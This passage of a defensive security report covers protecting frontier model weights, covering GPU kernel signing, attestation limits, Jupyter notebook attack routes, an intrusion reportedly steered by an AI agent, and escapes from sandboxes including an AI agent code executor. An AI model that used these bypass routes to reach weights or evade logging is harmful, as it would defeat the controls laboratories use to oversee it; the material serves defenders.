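If each job reads 2,000 Python files and the enclave runs 300 jobs a day, the team will get 600,000 log entries a day. Almost all should come from the same few signed releases, so the team can filter those out and review the rest. Some will be library files without execute permission, which engineers can fix in the build. Others will be start-up files, old helper scripts or code that one program pipes into another, and each needs an owner who can decide whether to package or remove it.

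Engineers can then turn on enforcement for one copy of the weight-serving process and leave the other copies in logging mode. If something breaks, the laboratory loses a small part of its capacity and users may not notice. Engineers should start with the file restriction because its failures are easier to trace to a particular file. After a week or two without problems, they can add the command ban, lock both settings and move on to batch jobs that run signed releases. Unreviewed experiments can stay in logging mode indefinitely if their machines can't read the weights.

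The loss of the Python prompt on machines that read weights is probably the change engineers will notice most. They should have diagnostic programs approved and ready before the command ban starts, or the first serious fault will create pressure to lift the ban.

A later software update can also undo this arrangement without an error message. If standard Python is installed beside the custom build or replaces it, both settings will stay on, but standard Python will ignore them. The binary allowlist can prevent this if it approves the custom interpreter by its exact hash and no other copy of Python.

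## Approving GPU kernels compiled while a job runs

Even a Python that refuses every unapproved script doesn't control all the code in a training job. Most of the calculation happens on the graphics processor (GPU), in small programs called kernels, and PyTorch often generates these while the job is running. (They have nothing to do with the Linux kernel.)

A typical kernel multiplies two matrices or adds up the rows of one. It can't open a file or a network connection, but it can normally read all the GPU memory its job uses, including the model's weights. A harmful kernel could copy weights into the job's results, or change the calculations slightly so the model learns the wrong thing.

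### From Python source to machine code

When a researcher applies torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, to a model, compilation doesn't start until the model first runs. A component called Dynamo then follows the Python bytecode and turns the model's operations into a graph, which records each calculation and where its inputs come from. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) explains that a second component, Inductor, turns this graph into kernels. Inductor writes many of them in Triton, a language for GPU programs that looks like Python.

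Triton translates each kernel through several intermediate forms into assembly language and then machine code. On NVIDIA hardware, the assembly language is PTX, and a separate program, ptxas, converts it into a binary file called a cubin. Inductor may also autotune a kernel by generating several versions, timing them on the GPU and keeping the fastest.

This compilation leaves many files on disk. According to Ulgen's *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile*, PyTorch by default saves its graphs, cubins and autotuning results in a folder under /tmp whose name includes the username. Inductor also writes a Python file that calls the kernels in the right order. Triton has its own cache in the user's home folder. In an example on an AMD GPU, Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) shows seven files for one kernel that adds two lists of numbers: the machine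 code, the assembly, three intermediate versions and two settings files.

Triton also generates a stub, a small library of CPU code that it usually compiles with the machine's C compiler. The Python process loads the stub into its own memory, and the stub passes the cubin to the GPU driver. The driver then copies the cubin into GPU memory and starts it.

A cubin is already machine code, so the driver doesn't need to compile it. But some libraries also include kernels as PTX so that they will run on GPUs released after the library. The driver compiles the PTX when a program loads it and stores the result in another cache, so kernels can still be compiled on a machine without Triton.

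### Why rules on the host miss the kernel but stop the job

An allowlist can check Python, the C compiler and ptxas because they are ordinary programs, and it can check the stub if library checks are on. But the GPU kernel never goes through execve, and Linux never maps it into memory as executable code. Linux treats a cubin as data that Python reads and passes to a driver.

Checks on container images cover slightly more. Red Hat (2026) points out that kernels are ordinary files stored in the container beside PyTorch, so image scanners and admission checks apply to them. These checks cover kernels already in the image, but not those that Triton compiles while the job runs.

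Stricter rules on the host can stop the job before its first Triton kernel runs. If Linux blocks loading libraries from any folder that the job can write to, Python can't load a newly built stub. Exempting the cache folder would get the job running, but it would mean trusting a folder that the job can write to.

A ban on memory that is both writable and executable would also affect oneDNN and FBGEMM, two libraries that PyTorch uses for calculations on the main processor, because they generate machine code in memory as they run. Training jobs that depend on them would probably fail. The ban still wouldn't give a laboratory control over what runs on the GPU, because the code for GPU kernels is in the GPU's memory.

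The caches also need attention because Triton loads a cached kernel if its name and arguments match, without verifying the contents. Red Hat considers it unclear whether an attacker could fully exploit this, but sees ample opportunity for it to cause crashes and corruption. PyTorch can share compiled results between machines through a Redis database, so anyone who can write to that database may be able to supply code to every job that reads from it.

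### Four ways to control compilation

A laboratory could compile the kernels in advance and include them in the signed release, or have a separate trusted service compile them on request. It could also sign the cache from an earlier run, or forbid compilation in the weight enclave. These options differ largely in what happens when an input has a new shape, meaning that its arrays have sizes the program hasn't processed before.

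| Approach | Start-up | New input shape | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile in advance | No kernel compilation | Needs a new release, unless the kernels cover a range of shapes | On the build system, before release |
| Trusted compilation service | Fast if the service already has the kernel | Job waits for the service | In the service |
| Signed cache | Fast if the cache is complete | Job stops, or compiles an unsigned kernel | During the run that fills the cache |
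| No compilation | No kernel compilation | Works immediately with general-purpose kernels | Only what the library's developers did |

PyTorch's *Reducing Compile Time* (2026) reports that a first compilation takes seconds to minutes for common models, and tens of minutes to a few hours for very large ones. Kabakibo and colleagues timed vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, with models small enough to fit on one GPU. Generating and storing the compiled graphs took 11 to 21 seconds, while loading them from a cache took 3 to 6 seconds.

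**Compiling in advance** gives reviewers the simplest rule. They approve the source, the build system compiles it, and nothing in the enclave needs a compiler. The build system can use the random-weight copy of the model that engineers use for testing instead of the frontier weights, because kernels normally depend on a model's structure and input shapes, not its weight values. The compiled files are small. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, reports about 15 MB for a 60 GB model.

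The build system needs the same type of GPU as the machines that will run the job, because PyTorch reuses cached results only when the GPU type and the versions of PyTorch and Triton match. If a release has no kernels for a particular GPU, it fails there, whereas a program that compiles as it runs would just start more slowly. This should rarely matter in an enclave, where the laboratory chooses every machine.

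Changing shapes are harder to plan for. If a fine-tuning program accepts texts of up to 4,096 tokens and needs a separate set of kernels for every length, the build system might have to produce 4,096 sets. Padding each text to the next multiple of 512 reduces that to eight, though the GPU wastes some work on the padding. Engineers can also tell PyTorch to compile one graph for a range of sizes. Because most language models repeat the same block many times, engineers can compile one block and reuse it, which leaves fewer kernels to build and test.

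PyTorch's ahead-of-time compiler, AOTInductor, is designed mainly for inference, so this approach suits a program that serves a trained model better than a training program that engineers are still changing.

**A trusted compilation service** would handle new shapes more easily. The job would send the service the name of an approved program and the shape it needs, and get back a signed kernel. The first job to need a kernel would wait for it to compile, but later jobs could reuse it. Sharing seems worthwhile, since H Company, an AI developer, made a 397-billion-parameter model warm up four to five times faster by sharing compiled results between copies of the model.

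The service must compile only approved source. Compiling a Triton kernel involves running Python, so a service that accepted arbitrary source would run arbitrary code and then sign the result. The service should probably also run inside the enclave, since otherwise every request would send data across the enclave's boundary.

**Signing the cache** requires the fewest changes, because engineers already copy caches between machines to save time. vLLM's documentation suggests copying its whole cache folder, and the documentation for SGLang, another serving program, recommends the same to avoid repeating slow autotuning. Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) presents a tool that packs the cache into a container image, which engineers can sign. In a demonstration with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a machine with two AMD GPUs, a ready-made cache cut start-up from 112 seconds to just over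 62. With GPU Kernel Manager, a related project, a Kubernetes cluster can verify the image's signature.

Red Hat's other tool checks individual kernel files when Triton looks them up. When its developers overwrote part of a signed file with random data, the program stopped with an error. But PyTorch and vLLM keep their own caches of compiled results, and later loads from those caches bypass the check. Red Hat's example also lets Triton compile any kernel that is missing from the signed cache. That is convenient in development, but in an enclave it would let unsigned kernels run whenever a job used a new shape. Red Hat describes both tools as work in progress, not supported products.

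If the cache came from a researcher's machine, an attacker on that machine could have altered a kernel before anyone signed it. The approved build system should therefore fill the cache, and the signature should cover the generated Python files as well as the cubins.

Comparing two independent builds would be a useful extra check, but the builds may differ even if nobody has tampered with them. AWS describes the compiled files as deterministic for a given configuration. But autotuning chooses kernels by speed, so small timing differences could change the choice. According to PyTorch's documentation, information saved from earlier runs can also affect how later ones compile. Engineers would need to hold the kernel choices and the saved information constant before they could treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering.

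**Forbidding compilation** means running the model in eager mode, where Python calls general-purpose kernels one operation at a time. vLLM has a single option for this. AWS reports that torch.compile increases throughput by 5–30% over eager mode, so a service that needs 1,000 GPUs with compilation would need 1,050 to 1,300 without it. The extra GPUs would be a very large expense for a popular model, but may be acceptable for interpretability, where researchers try many shapes and care less about throughput.

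Turning off torch.compile isn't enough to enforce the ban. Some libraries contain handwritten Triton kernels, which still compile when a program first uses them, and the driver can still compile PTX. Engineers would have to replace those kernels, remove the compilers from the container and disable the driver's PTX compiler.

For long training runs, start-up time is a weak argument against any of these controls. An hour of compilation adds less than 0.1% to a 60-day run. The bigger drawback is the wait for approval when a mid-run fix changes the kernels.

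### Signed code on the accelerator

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further than any of these approaches. It requires a signature on all code that runs on AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) in weight enclaves, explicitly including "operator binaries", the compiled kernels that carry out a model's operations. The accelerator itself must verify the signature before it runs the code.

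Software on the host, the ordinary computer that controls the GPU, checks a signed cache or release, so an attacker who takes over the host can skip the check. The draft is meant to protect the weights even from such an attacker.

Signatures also don't prevent what the draft calls composition attacks. A model needs some operations that copy data and others that return results, and each may be harmless and properly signed. But an attacker who controls the order of these operations and the memory addresses they use could make a legitimate copy operation put the model's weights where its answer should be. Reviewing each kernel separately wouldn't reveal this. The draft therefore also asks laboratories to prevent approved operations from being combined in this way, and suggests two methods.

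### Checking the order of tasks

One method is to have the accelerator's firmware check the whole sequence of operations. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype built by modifying the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A AI chip. The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the host.

The model's owner encrypts the weights and kernels and computes an authentication code over the kernels in their approved order. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid code. The host copies the encrypted files to the chip and fills a queue with tasks, each pointing to a kernel. The person who supplies the input data provides a second code covering the addresses of those kernels.

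When the host signals the chip to start, the firmware first cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory. It then checks the addresses in the queue, decrypts the kernels, and checks their contents and order. It decrypts the weights only if everything matches, so they stay encrypted if the host has added, removed or reordered a task.

In tests by Dhar and colleagues, this generally added less than 0.1% to inference time for Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The overhead was 16% for a tiny model with a 50-token input, mainly because the inference was short.

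These results are encouraging for serving a model, but they come from inference on a single chip with one request at a time. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and its operations may vary from step to step. Eager mode is even harder, because the chip receives each operation as Python reaches it, so there is no complete sequence to approve in advance. The check also doesn't establish that an approved sequence is safe, so someone still has to do that before signing it.

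### Verified fused kernels

The draft also suggests allowing only fused kernels that the laboratory has verified. Fusing combines several operations into one kernel, so the host has fewer kernels to rearrange. The laboratory would have to show that no kernel leaks data, alone or combined with others.

A laboratory could start on this without waiting for a chip maker to change its firmware, although Thiergart and colleagues expect it to complicate the laboratory's own engineering. They cite Ascend-CC as a prototype of sequence checking but give no example of a working system that uses verified fused kernels. The closest precedent may be Honeycomb, a research system that analyses GPU programs before they load. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) mentions it among earlier work.

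Verification would be easiest for a model whose structure rarely changes. Each new structure or optimisation could require another proof, so researchers who change the model every day would gain little from verification. The enclave would still need its output limit even if every kernel were perfect, because the model's answers have to leave the enclave.

### What NVIDIA hardware verifies

NVIDIA's recent GPUs offer confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory so the host's operator can't read it.

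The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. It can also produce a signed attestation report, and Gu and colleagues found that this report contains 64 records of hashes for components such as firmware and settings. A customer compares these hashes with NVIDIA's published values before trusting the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a second report measures the software loaded when the virtual machine launches. Neither report includes a kernel that Triton compiles later.

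After attestation, the customer's kernels run without changes. NVIDIA presents this as an advantage, and for most customers it is one. Encryption and authentication protect kernels on their way to the GPU, so an outsider can't easily read or alter them. But this protection shows only that a kernel came from the virtual machine, so if an attacker controls the virtual machine, the GPU will accept the attacker's kernels too.

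Thiergart and colleagues make a similar criticism of Blackwell, the GPU generation that followed Hopper. Blackwell's code verification and memory isolation depend on the main processor's protections, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control its own protections. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model.

Gu and colleagues found that some of the information sent with the driver's control commands on the H100, a Hopper GPU, was unencrypted. An attacker on the host could change it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers couldn't determine how well NVIDIA protects the route that carries kernels, because its CUDA software is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

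For AI laboratories with dedicated machines, NVIDIA currently offers a set-up that keeps the data centre's owner out but still requires trust in the laboratory's own host software and administrators. This could help against a dishonest data centre, but it does much less against a stolen administrator account, which is closer to the threat the SL5 draft addresses.

A laboratory can still use attestation to strengthen its own kernel checks by building the signature check into the virtual machine's image, removing the compilers, and releasing the weights' decryption key only if both attestation reports are correct. An attacker who started a different image wouldn't get the key, but one who broke into the approved virtual machine after launch could still run unsigned kernels, since the GPU doesn't check them.

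### Feasibility for training and interpretability

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether sequence checks or fused kernels are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. They also don't know whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time.

Laboratories can investigate part of the first question on the GPUs they already have, using profiling tools to record which kernels a job runs and in what order. Approving sequences is realistic for serving if a week of it produces only a few dozen distinct ones. If interpretability work produces a new sequence every few minutes over a week, reviewers could not keep a list of approved sequences up to date.

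## Deciding where Jupyter notebooks may run

A laboratory can sign scripts and compile GPU kernels in advance because that code exists before the job starts. In a notebook, researchers write code while the program is running, so reviewers can't approve it beforehand. A laboratory that protects frontier weights therefore needs a rule for which machines may run Jupyter, the best-known notebook software.

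### How a cell runs

Jupyter has three main parts. The researcher types code into a page in a web browser. The page connects to the Jupyter server, which often runs on a more powerful machine elsewhere. The server starts a separate program, the notebook kernel, which runs the code and keeps the results in memory. (It is unrelated to the Linux kernel or GPU kernels.) For Python notebooks, the kernel is normally an ordinary Python process with some extra software loaded.

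Suppose a researcher has loaded a model and wants the average activation in layer 40. Activations are the intermediate values a model calculates as it processes text. The researcher types a line of Python into a notebook cell and presses Shift+Enter. The page sends the code to the server in a message called an execute_request, and the server passes it to the notebook kernel. According to Project Jupyter's *Messaging in Jupyter*, the message carries the code as a single string. The notebook kernel runs the code inside its own process, where the model and all earlier variables are still in memory, and sends the output back through the server to the page.

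The allowlist checks Python when the server starts the notebook kernel, but doesn't check again when a user runs a cell, perhaps days later. The Linux setting that makes a cooperating interpreter refuse typed commands doesn't help either, because it would block every cell or none.

When a researcher saves a notebook, the server writes it to disk as an .ipynb file. Project Jupyter explains that the kernel, which runs the code, receives only cells and never the file. A researcher can type a cell, run it, delete it and then save, and the file will contain no trace of it. They can also run cells in any order. A rule that approved .ipynb files would therefore check a record of the work, which might be incomplete.

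### What a notebook's signature means

Jupyter signs notebooks to control how it displays their saved output, but an auditor could easily mistake the signature for code approval.

A notebook stores results as well as code, and those results can include web content with JavaScript, which a browser would run as soon as someone opened the file. To prevent this, the server computes a signature when a user runs and saves a notebook. Project Jupyter describes the signature as a digest of the notebook's contents combined with a secret key. The server stores the signature in a database that only that user can write to. When the user opens a notebook, the server recomputes the signature and looks for it in the database. If it finds a match, it displays the saved web content and lets its scripts run. Otherwise it removes anything that could run.

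Jupyter lets users run notebooks whether they are signed or unsigned, so a researcher can open a stranger's unsigned notebook and run every cell. Project Jupyter's *Security in the Jupyter notebook server* states that once a user decides to run code, it "should be allowed to do anything". A signature is evidence that this user has run the notebook before, but not that anyone else has read it.

Jupyter also signs messages to the notebook kernel with a key that is normally stored in a connection file. The kernel can then reject messages from anyone without the key, but a malicious cell sent by someone who has the key still gets a valid signature.

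### Ways into a notebook server

Anyone who can send cells to a notebook kernel can run code with the access of the person who started it. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks on High-Performance Computing Systems* (2025), from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, states that under the centre's policies a notebook is "a backdoor into the user's account".

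The decision is difficult partly because Jupyter began as software for one person on one computer. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) found no security problems in the notebook documents it examined, but many fixes for common web flaws in the software that serves them.

Exposed Jupyter servers are the simplest way for an attacker to get in. If someone connects a server to the internet and turns off authentication, any visitor can run code on it, and a weak password offers only slightly more protection.

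**Stolen tokens and cookies** can give an attacker access even to a server that requires a login. Jupyter normally generates a random token at start-up, and anyone who has the token can use the server. A flaw fixed in 2026 let a malicious notebook steal the token with one click, according to Project Jupyter's *Security releases*. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-40934* reports that in Jupyter Server 2.17.0 and earlier, a stolen login cookie kept working after a password change and a restart, so an administrator who reset the password after a break-in would not have locked the attacker out.

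Jupyter terminals give the user a shell in the browser. Commands typed there don't pass through the notebook kernel, so a log of executed cells doesn't include them. Most research doesn't need terminals, and an administrator can turn them off.

**Extensions** add features to the page or the server. Administrators can set an allowlist of extensions that users may install, but JupyterLab, Jupyter's fuller interface, didn't enforce it correctly in versions 4.0.0 to 4.5.6 (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-42266*, 2026). This matters most where users can't run code on the server, because otherwise they could install a package from a cell anyway. GitLab's *GHSA-h5v5-8746-g7mm* (2026) describes how users could bypass an administrator's locks on plugins, and Debian fixed a flaw that let users install a blocked package by spelling its name differently. A laboratory would do better to build the extensions it wants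 into a read-only image and remove the installer.

**Malicious notebook files** can compromise a user who never runs a cell. In one flaw, JupyterLab's filter for untrusted web content let through buttons that could trigger JupyterLab's own commands. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42557* (2026), a single click on such a button, hidden in saved output, could run arbitrary code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2681* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10 on the older scoring system and 8.6 on the newer one. In another flaw, a script in a converted notebook's output could take over the session of a user who viewed it and run code in the notebook kernel. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44727* (2026) lists a severity of 9.3 on the newer system but only 5.4 on the older one. Jupyter Server 2.20 fixed this second flaw.

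Malicious files are probably a bigger concern for a frontier laboratory than exposed servers. An isolated network stops outsiders from reaching the server, but colleagues on that network still send each other notebooks.

### Exposed servers and recorded attacks

Internet scans give a rough idea of how many Jupyter servers outsiders can find. Bitsight's *Project Jupyter Jupyterhub Global Footprint* counts 3,724 servers in the United States running JupyterHub, the multi-user version, or 42.54% of the total, which implies about 8,750 worldwide. Bitsight also matched 4,507 servers to a single 2026 vulnerability. Most visible servers presumably require a login. In an older search, Aqua Security found 10,000 visible Jupyter notebooks, of which 70 had no authentication. CyberScoop reported that in 2024 Aqua found around 150 servers that let outsiders run code.

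Attackers find open servers quickly. In September 2023, one took over a decoy server in 195 seconds with about six basic commands, according to Dark Reading. In most known campaigns, attackers wanted computing power or bandwidth. In August 2024, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned of attackers who used notebooks to flood other sites with traffic (*Ongoing “Panamorfi” Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Campaign Targeting Misconfigured Jupyter Notebooks*, 2024). Later that year, others used hijacked servers to restream sports broadcasts. Gould (2025) described a campaign that installed cryptocurrency miners on Windows and Linux, and another miner, Koske, followed in July. News reports described the servers of Koske's victims only as "misconfigured". In a forum thread titled *Koske malware*, a reply apparently from the report's author clarified that this meant JupyterLab on the internet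 with no authentication.

The attackers in 2026 were after credentials. On 8 April, the developers of marimo, a smaller rival to Jupyter, disclosed that its built-in terminal accepted connections without a login. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that someone attacked one of the security company's decoy servers 9 hours and 41 minutes later, although nobody had published a working exploit. The attacker later took the planted credentials in under three minutes.

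A month later, an attacker used the same flaw to get much further. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes how the intruder found cloud credentials on the notebook's machine, used them to fetch a login key for another server, and copied an internal database from there. The attack took about 69 minutes. Clark concludes that an AI agent chose the later steps as it went. Part of the evidence is a planning note in Chinese that appeared among the commands.

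None of these reports mentions stolen model weights. All the attackers came in from the internet, so the reports are weak evidence of how likely an attack is inside an isolated enclave. They are better evidence of what an attacker can gain by reaching a notebook, because researchers' notebooks often have passwords and keys within reach. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) lists expensively trained AI models among the things at risk.

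### Four policies for notebooks near weights

Notebooks can stay in the research environment, where researchers use them most. The decision is harder for work on frontier weights. The table lists the policies from strictest to loosest.

| Policy | Cost when debugging | Cost when exploring activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ban notebooks near weights | Engineers rely on logs and diagnostic programs approved earlier | Each new question needs a new program |
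| Convert notebooks to reviewed programs | A fix needs another review | Repeating a measurement is quick, but changing it is slow |
| Allow notebooks that use a restricted model interface | Researchers can debug their own code but not the model's | Only the measurements that the interface offers |
| Allow isolated sessions with cell logging | Very little, apart from missing packages and internet access | Very little until results have to leave |

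The SL5 draft calls for banning notebooks in weight enclaves. The ban has to cover more than Jupyter, because code editors can also start a notebook kernel and Python has its own interactive prompt. Leaving all of this software out of the enclave's images is more reliable than a written rule.

Waiting for approval can severely delay research. A researcher who notices something odd in a model's activations might need 30 steps to explain it, each depending on the last. In a notebook, this might take an afternoon. If each step needs a new program and each approval takes two hours, the waiting alone adds up to 60 hours, or seven and a half working days.

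**Conversion** suits notebooks whose code no longer changes much. The researcher develops the notebook on a small model in the research environment, then restarts the kernel and runs all the cells from top to bottom. This often reveals that a result depended on a cell they had since changed or deleted. Jupyter's nbconvert tool can then export the cells as a Python script. An engineer removes the plots and notebook-only commands, turns the values that researchers will want to change into typed settings, and sends the program through the usual review and signing.

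Another tool, Papermill, can run the notebook file itself with new parameter values. That saves the engineer some work, but reviewers must then read a file that mixes code with old output. An exported script is easier to review, as is a marimo notebook, which is a plain Python file. Conversion should take place outside the enclave because nbconvert also needed two security fixes in 2026, according to *Jupyter Notebook v7.17.1 Security Advisory*.

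The first conversion might take a day or two. After that, a researcher can run the same measurement on a hundred prompts without asking anyone, so for routine evaluations this policy is much less disruptive than a ban.

**A restricted model interface** keeps the notebook outside the enclave and lets it send requests to a service that holds the weights. Researchers can change their own code as often as they like. But activations are large. If a model has 100 layers and 16,384 two-byte values per layer for each token, a 2,000-token text produces about 6.5 GB of activations. A tight output limit would prevent the notebook from copying them all, so the service would have to calculate averages and other summaries itself, which will frustrate researchers who don't yet know which summary to ask for.

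**An isolated session** lets the researcher run any notebook cell in the same environment as the weights. Each person needs their own container or machine and their own notebook kernel. On a shared machine, another user who can read the kernel's connection file could send cells to the kernel. GitLab also warns that on shared storage with weak permissions, another user could plant a malicious JupyterLab settings file.

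Supercomputing centres have used parts of this design for years. *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (2017) describes a system that starts each notebook as a scheduled job under the logged-in user's identity. The San Diego centre's service puts each notebook behind an encrypted proxy that requires a token. Both make it easier to control who reaches a notebook, but neither restricts what a user's cells do with files the user can already read. An enclave would also need to block the session's internet access and strictly limit its output.

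Most laboratories could sensibly ban notebooks on machines that train or serve frontier models, convert the measurements that people repeat, and offer the interface for everything else. They could then give isolated sessions to the few interpretability researchers whose work the interface can't support.

### Logging the cells

Cell logging gives investigators the text that an operating system's log leaves out. The Jupyter server is the natural place to log cells because every message from the page passes through it. A modified server could write each execute_request to a separate machine before forwarding the request to the kernel. If the log stayed on the same machine, a malicious cell might be able to edit it.

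Every Jupyter message has a header with an identifier, a session, a username and a date. The sending program fills in the username, so the log should also record who logged in.

Logging only the visible cells misses some of the code that runs. If a client marks a request as "silent", the notebook kernel runs the code without adding it to the history or broadcasting its output. A request can also include a separate field of expressions for the notebook kernel to evaluate. Debugging messages travel on a different channel from these requests, so the server should log whole messages on both channels. The administrator should also turn off terminals and block direct connections to the notebook kernel.

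Even a complete log may not contain all the code that ran, because a cell can import a module or execute text read from a file, and the log will contain only the line that did so. Python's audit hooks can record some of the rest. In 2024, Cao, of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, listed auditing notebook kernels and interpreting Jupyter's network traffic as research problems, so a laboratory may have to build much of the tooling itself.

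If 20 interpretability researchers each run 100 cells, the log grows by 2,000 cells a day. A security team can't study all of them, but it can search for cells that open weight files directly or write unusually large results, and read a random sample of the rest. Reviewing the log mainly helps after an incident, so the output limit has to prevent one.

### Hosted notebooks

Many organisations use notebooks managed by a cloud provider. The notebook server and kernel then run on the provider's machines, so an allowlist on the researcher's laptop cannot control them.

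Loading frontier weights into a hosted notebook would put a copy on machines the laboratory doesn't control, outside its output limits and cell logs. Hosted notebooks are reasonable for public models and public data. Even then, they shouldn't hold credentials for the laboratory's own systems, given how quickly the marimo attackers used the ones they found.

Some hosted services can also connect their web page to a notebook kernel on the customer's own machine. Cells sent from an outside website then run on a computer inside the laboratory, so the laboratory should block these connections on any machine that can reach protected systems. An enclave with no internet connection blocks them automatically.

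### AI agents that write and run cells

AI agents can now write a cell, run it, read the output and write the next one. This makes exploratory research much faster but also greatly increases the amount of code that nobody has read. An agent that runs a cell every 30 seconds for eight hours runs 960 a day. With one agent for each of the 20 researchers in the logging example, the daily total would rise from 2,000 cells to about 21,200.

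If researchers had to approve each cell, they would have to make a decision every 30 seconds all day, and most would soon start clicking "approve" without reading. Approval could still work if it covered only a few kinds of cell, such as those that write files outside the session.

Jupyter's design also makes it hard to tell who wrote what. Several clients can connect to one notebook kernel, so an agent can work in the same session as the researcher, with the same variables and access. The log may show the two under one login, with different session identifiers. If each agent had its own account, the laboratory could identify the agent's cells and give it less access than the researcher has.

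In the research environment, agents can run cells freely if their sessions contain nothing whose loss would seriously harm the laboratory. Near frontier weights, the restricted interface suits an agent better than a person, because an agent can tolerate clumsy requests and try many of them. If a question needs free-form code beside the weights, the agent could propose the cells and the researcher could run them in an isolated session. This would slow the agent to human reading speed, but the delay is probably acceptable for this small part of the work.

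## Confining code that nobody has reviewed

Signatures, script checks and notebook rules suit the few machines that read frontier weights. On other machines, a laboratory can assume an experiment's code may be anything, including malware from a hijacked package, and use a sandbox to limit what the code can reach.

### Why Python can't confine itself

The most convenient sandbox would be Python itself with the dangerous functions removed, because it would start instantly and need no help from an administrator. Programmers have tried this repeatedly, usually by hiding functions such as `open()` from the untrusted code.

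Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, spent three years on one such project, pysandbox. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) explains why it failed. Someone found the first escape three months after version 1.0, and others followed. Each fix blocked another language feature. In 2013, a public security challenge produced two more escapes in less than a day, one of which used error messages to read files that the code had no permission to open.

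Blocking the obvious functions in pysandbox was not enough because unrelated parts of Python could do the same things indirectly. The interpreter's two main source folders held more than 126,000 lines of C code, and a single bug could defeat the sandbox. The fixes had also made pysandbox almost unusable, since untrusted code couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data types. Stinner gave up and recommended putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. When another developer tried to build a sandbox inside Python in 2016, Fijalkowski (2016), in *Challenge*, backed Stinner's advice against it.

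AI developers have run into the same problem. Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for building AI agents, includes a restricted Python executor for code that a model writes. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes an escape in which code used permitted modules to run arbitrary commands on the host. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) records a second escape, rated 7.6 out of 10 for severity. A restricted executor may catch an agent's accidental mistakes, but a laboratory shouldn't rely on it as a security boundary.

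### Filters and containers

Linux has two features for confining a process from outside the language. Seccomp, a system-call filter, limits the requests that a program can make to the kernel. Landlock limits the files and folders that the program can use. Any program that the process starts inherits both restrictions, so a Python script can't escape them by launching a shell. The checks are brief and should barely slow a training job that spends most of its time on the GPU.

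A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the network and other processes. Most researchers already use containers, and programs inside them run at nearly full speed because they are ordinary processes on the host. But these programs share the host's Linux kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let an attacker take control of the whole machine, including every other container.

The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) describes a flaw that let an ordinary user change four bytes in the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read. That was enough to become root, the user with full control of the machine. The flaw, called Copy Fail, had been in most versions of Linux since 2017. Taeyang Lee, of the security company Theori, found it with AI-assisted analysis. The scanning took about an hour, according to the security company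 Bugcrowd. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned on 1 May that a working exploit was already in circulation and that cloud and Kubernetes systems were at risk. If AI can find such flaws this quickly, laboratories should probably expect more of them.

Copy Fail also gives some reason to use system-call filters. The attack needed a kernel encryption interface that few programs use, and Bugcrowd advised organisations that already blocked the interface to patch at their normal pace. A filter for experiments should therefore block whatever the experiments don't need. Engineers have to test the filter first, because NVIDIA's CUDA software can fail to start if a call it uses to create temporary files in memory is blocked.

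### gVisor, virtual machines and separate hardware

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel between the program and Linux. When a program inside it makes a system call, gVisor handles the call itself in an ordinary process. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* explains that this process also runs behind a strict system-call filter. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor and then find a flaw in the small part of Linux that it can still use. Bugcrowd lists gVisor among the systems that Copy Fail didn't affect.

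The extra work slows each system call, so a program that opens a million small image files slows down more than one that multiplies matrices. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, which covers Google's managed sandboxes for Kubernetes, suggests small virtual machines for programs that make large numbers of quick system calls.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own complete Linux kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine, and needs another flaw in the virtualisation software or the processor to reach the host. Google Cloud puts the fixed overhead at a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory for each pod, the Kubernetes unit that holds one or more containers. The overhead for 200 pods would be 50 cores and about 25 GiB of memory.

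A microVM takes one or two seconds to start, and gVisor takes less than 200 milliseconds. Neither delay matters for a six-hour training run. But if an agent ran 960 pieces of code a day, each in a new sandbox, microVMs would add 16 to 32 minutes of waiting and gVisor about three. Keeping one microVM for a whole task avoids most of that delay.

Separate hardware is the strongest option. An experiment with its own physical machine shares no processor, memory or kernel with other work, although it usually still shares a network and storage. The job runs at full speed, but the machine sits idle when the experiment doesn't need it.

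| Boundary | Shared with the host | What a flaw could expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call filter and Landlock | The Linux kernel and any files or services left open | The whole machine | Very little for most training |
| Container | The Linux kernel | The whole machine and its other containers | Very little |
| gVisor | A small part of the Linux kernel | The gVisor process first, then the host | Slower system calls; start-up under 200 ms |
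| MicroVM | The virtualisation software and the processor | The virtual machine first, then the host | A quarter of a core, 130 MiB and one to two seconds |
| Separate machine | The network, storage and management systems | That machine and whatever it can reach | Idle hardware |

The table leaves out the GPU, which most machine learning experiments need and which weakens several of these boundaries.

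### Sharing the GPU driver

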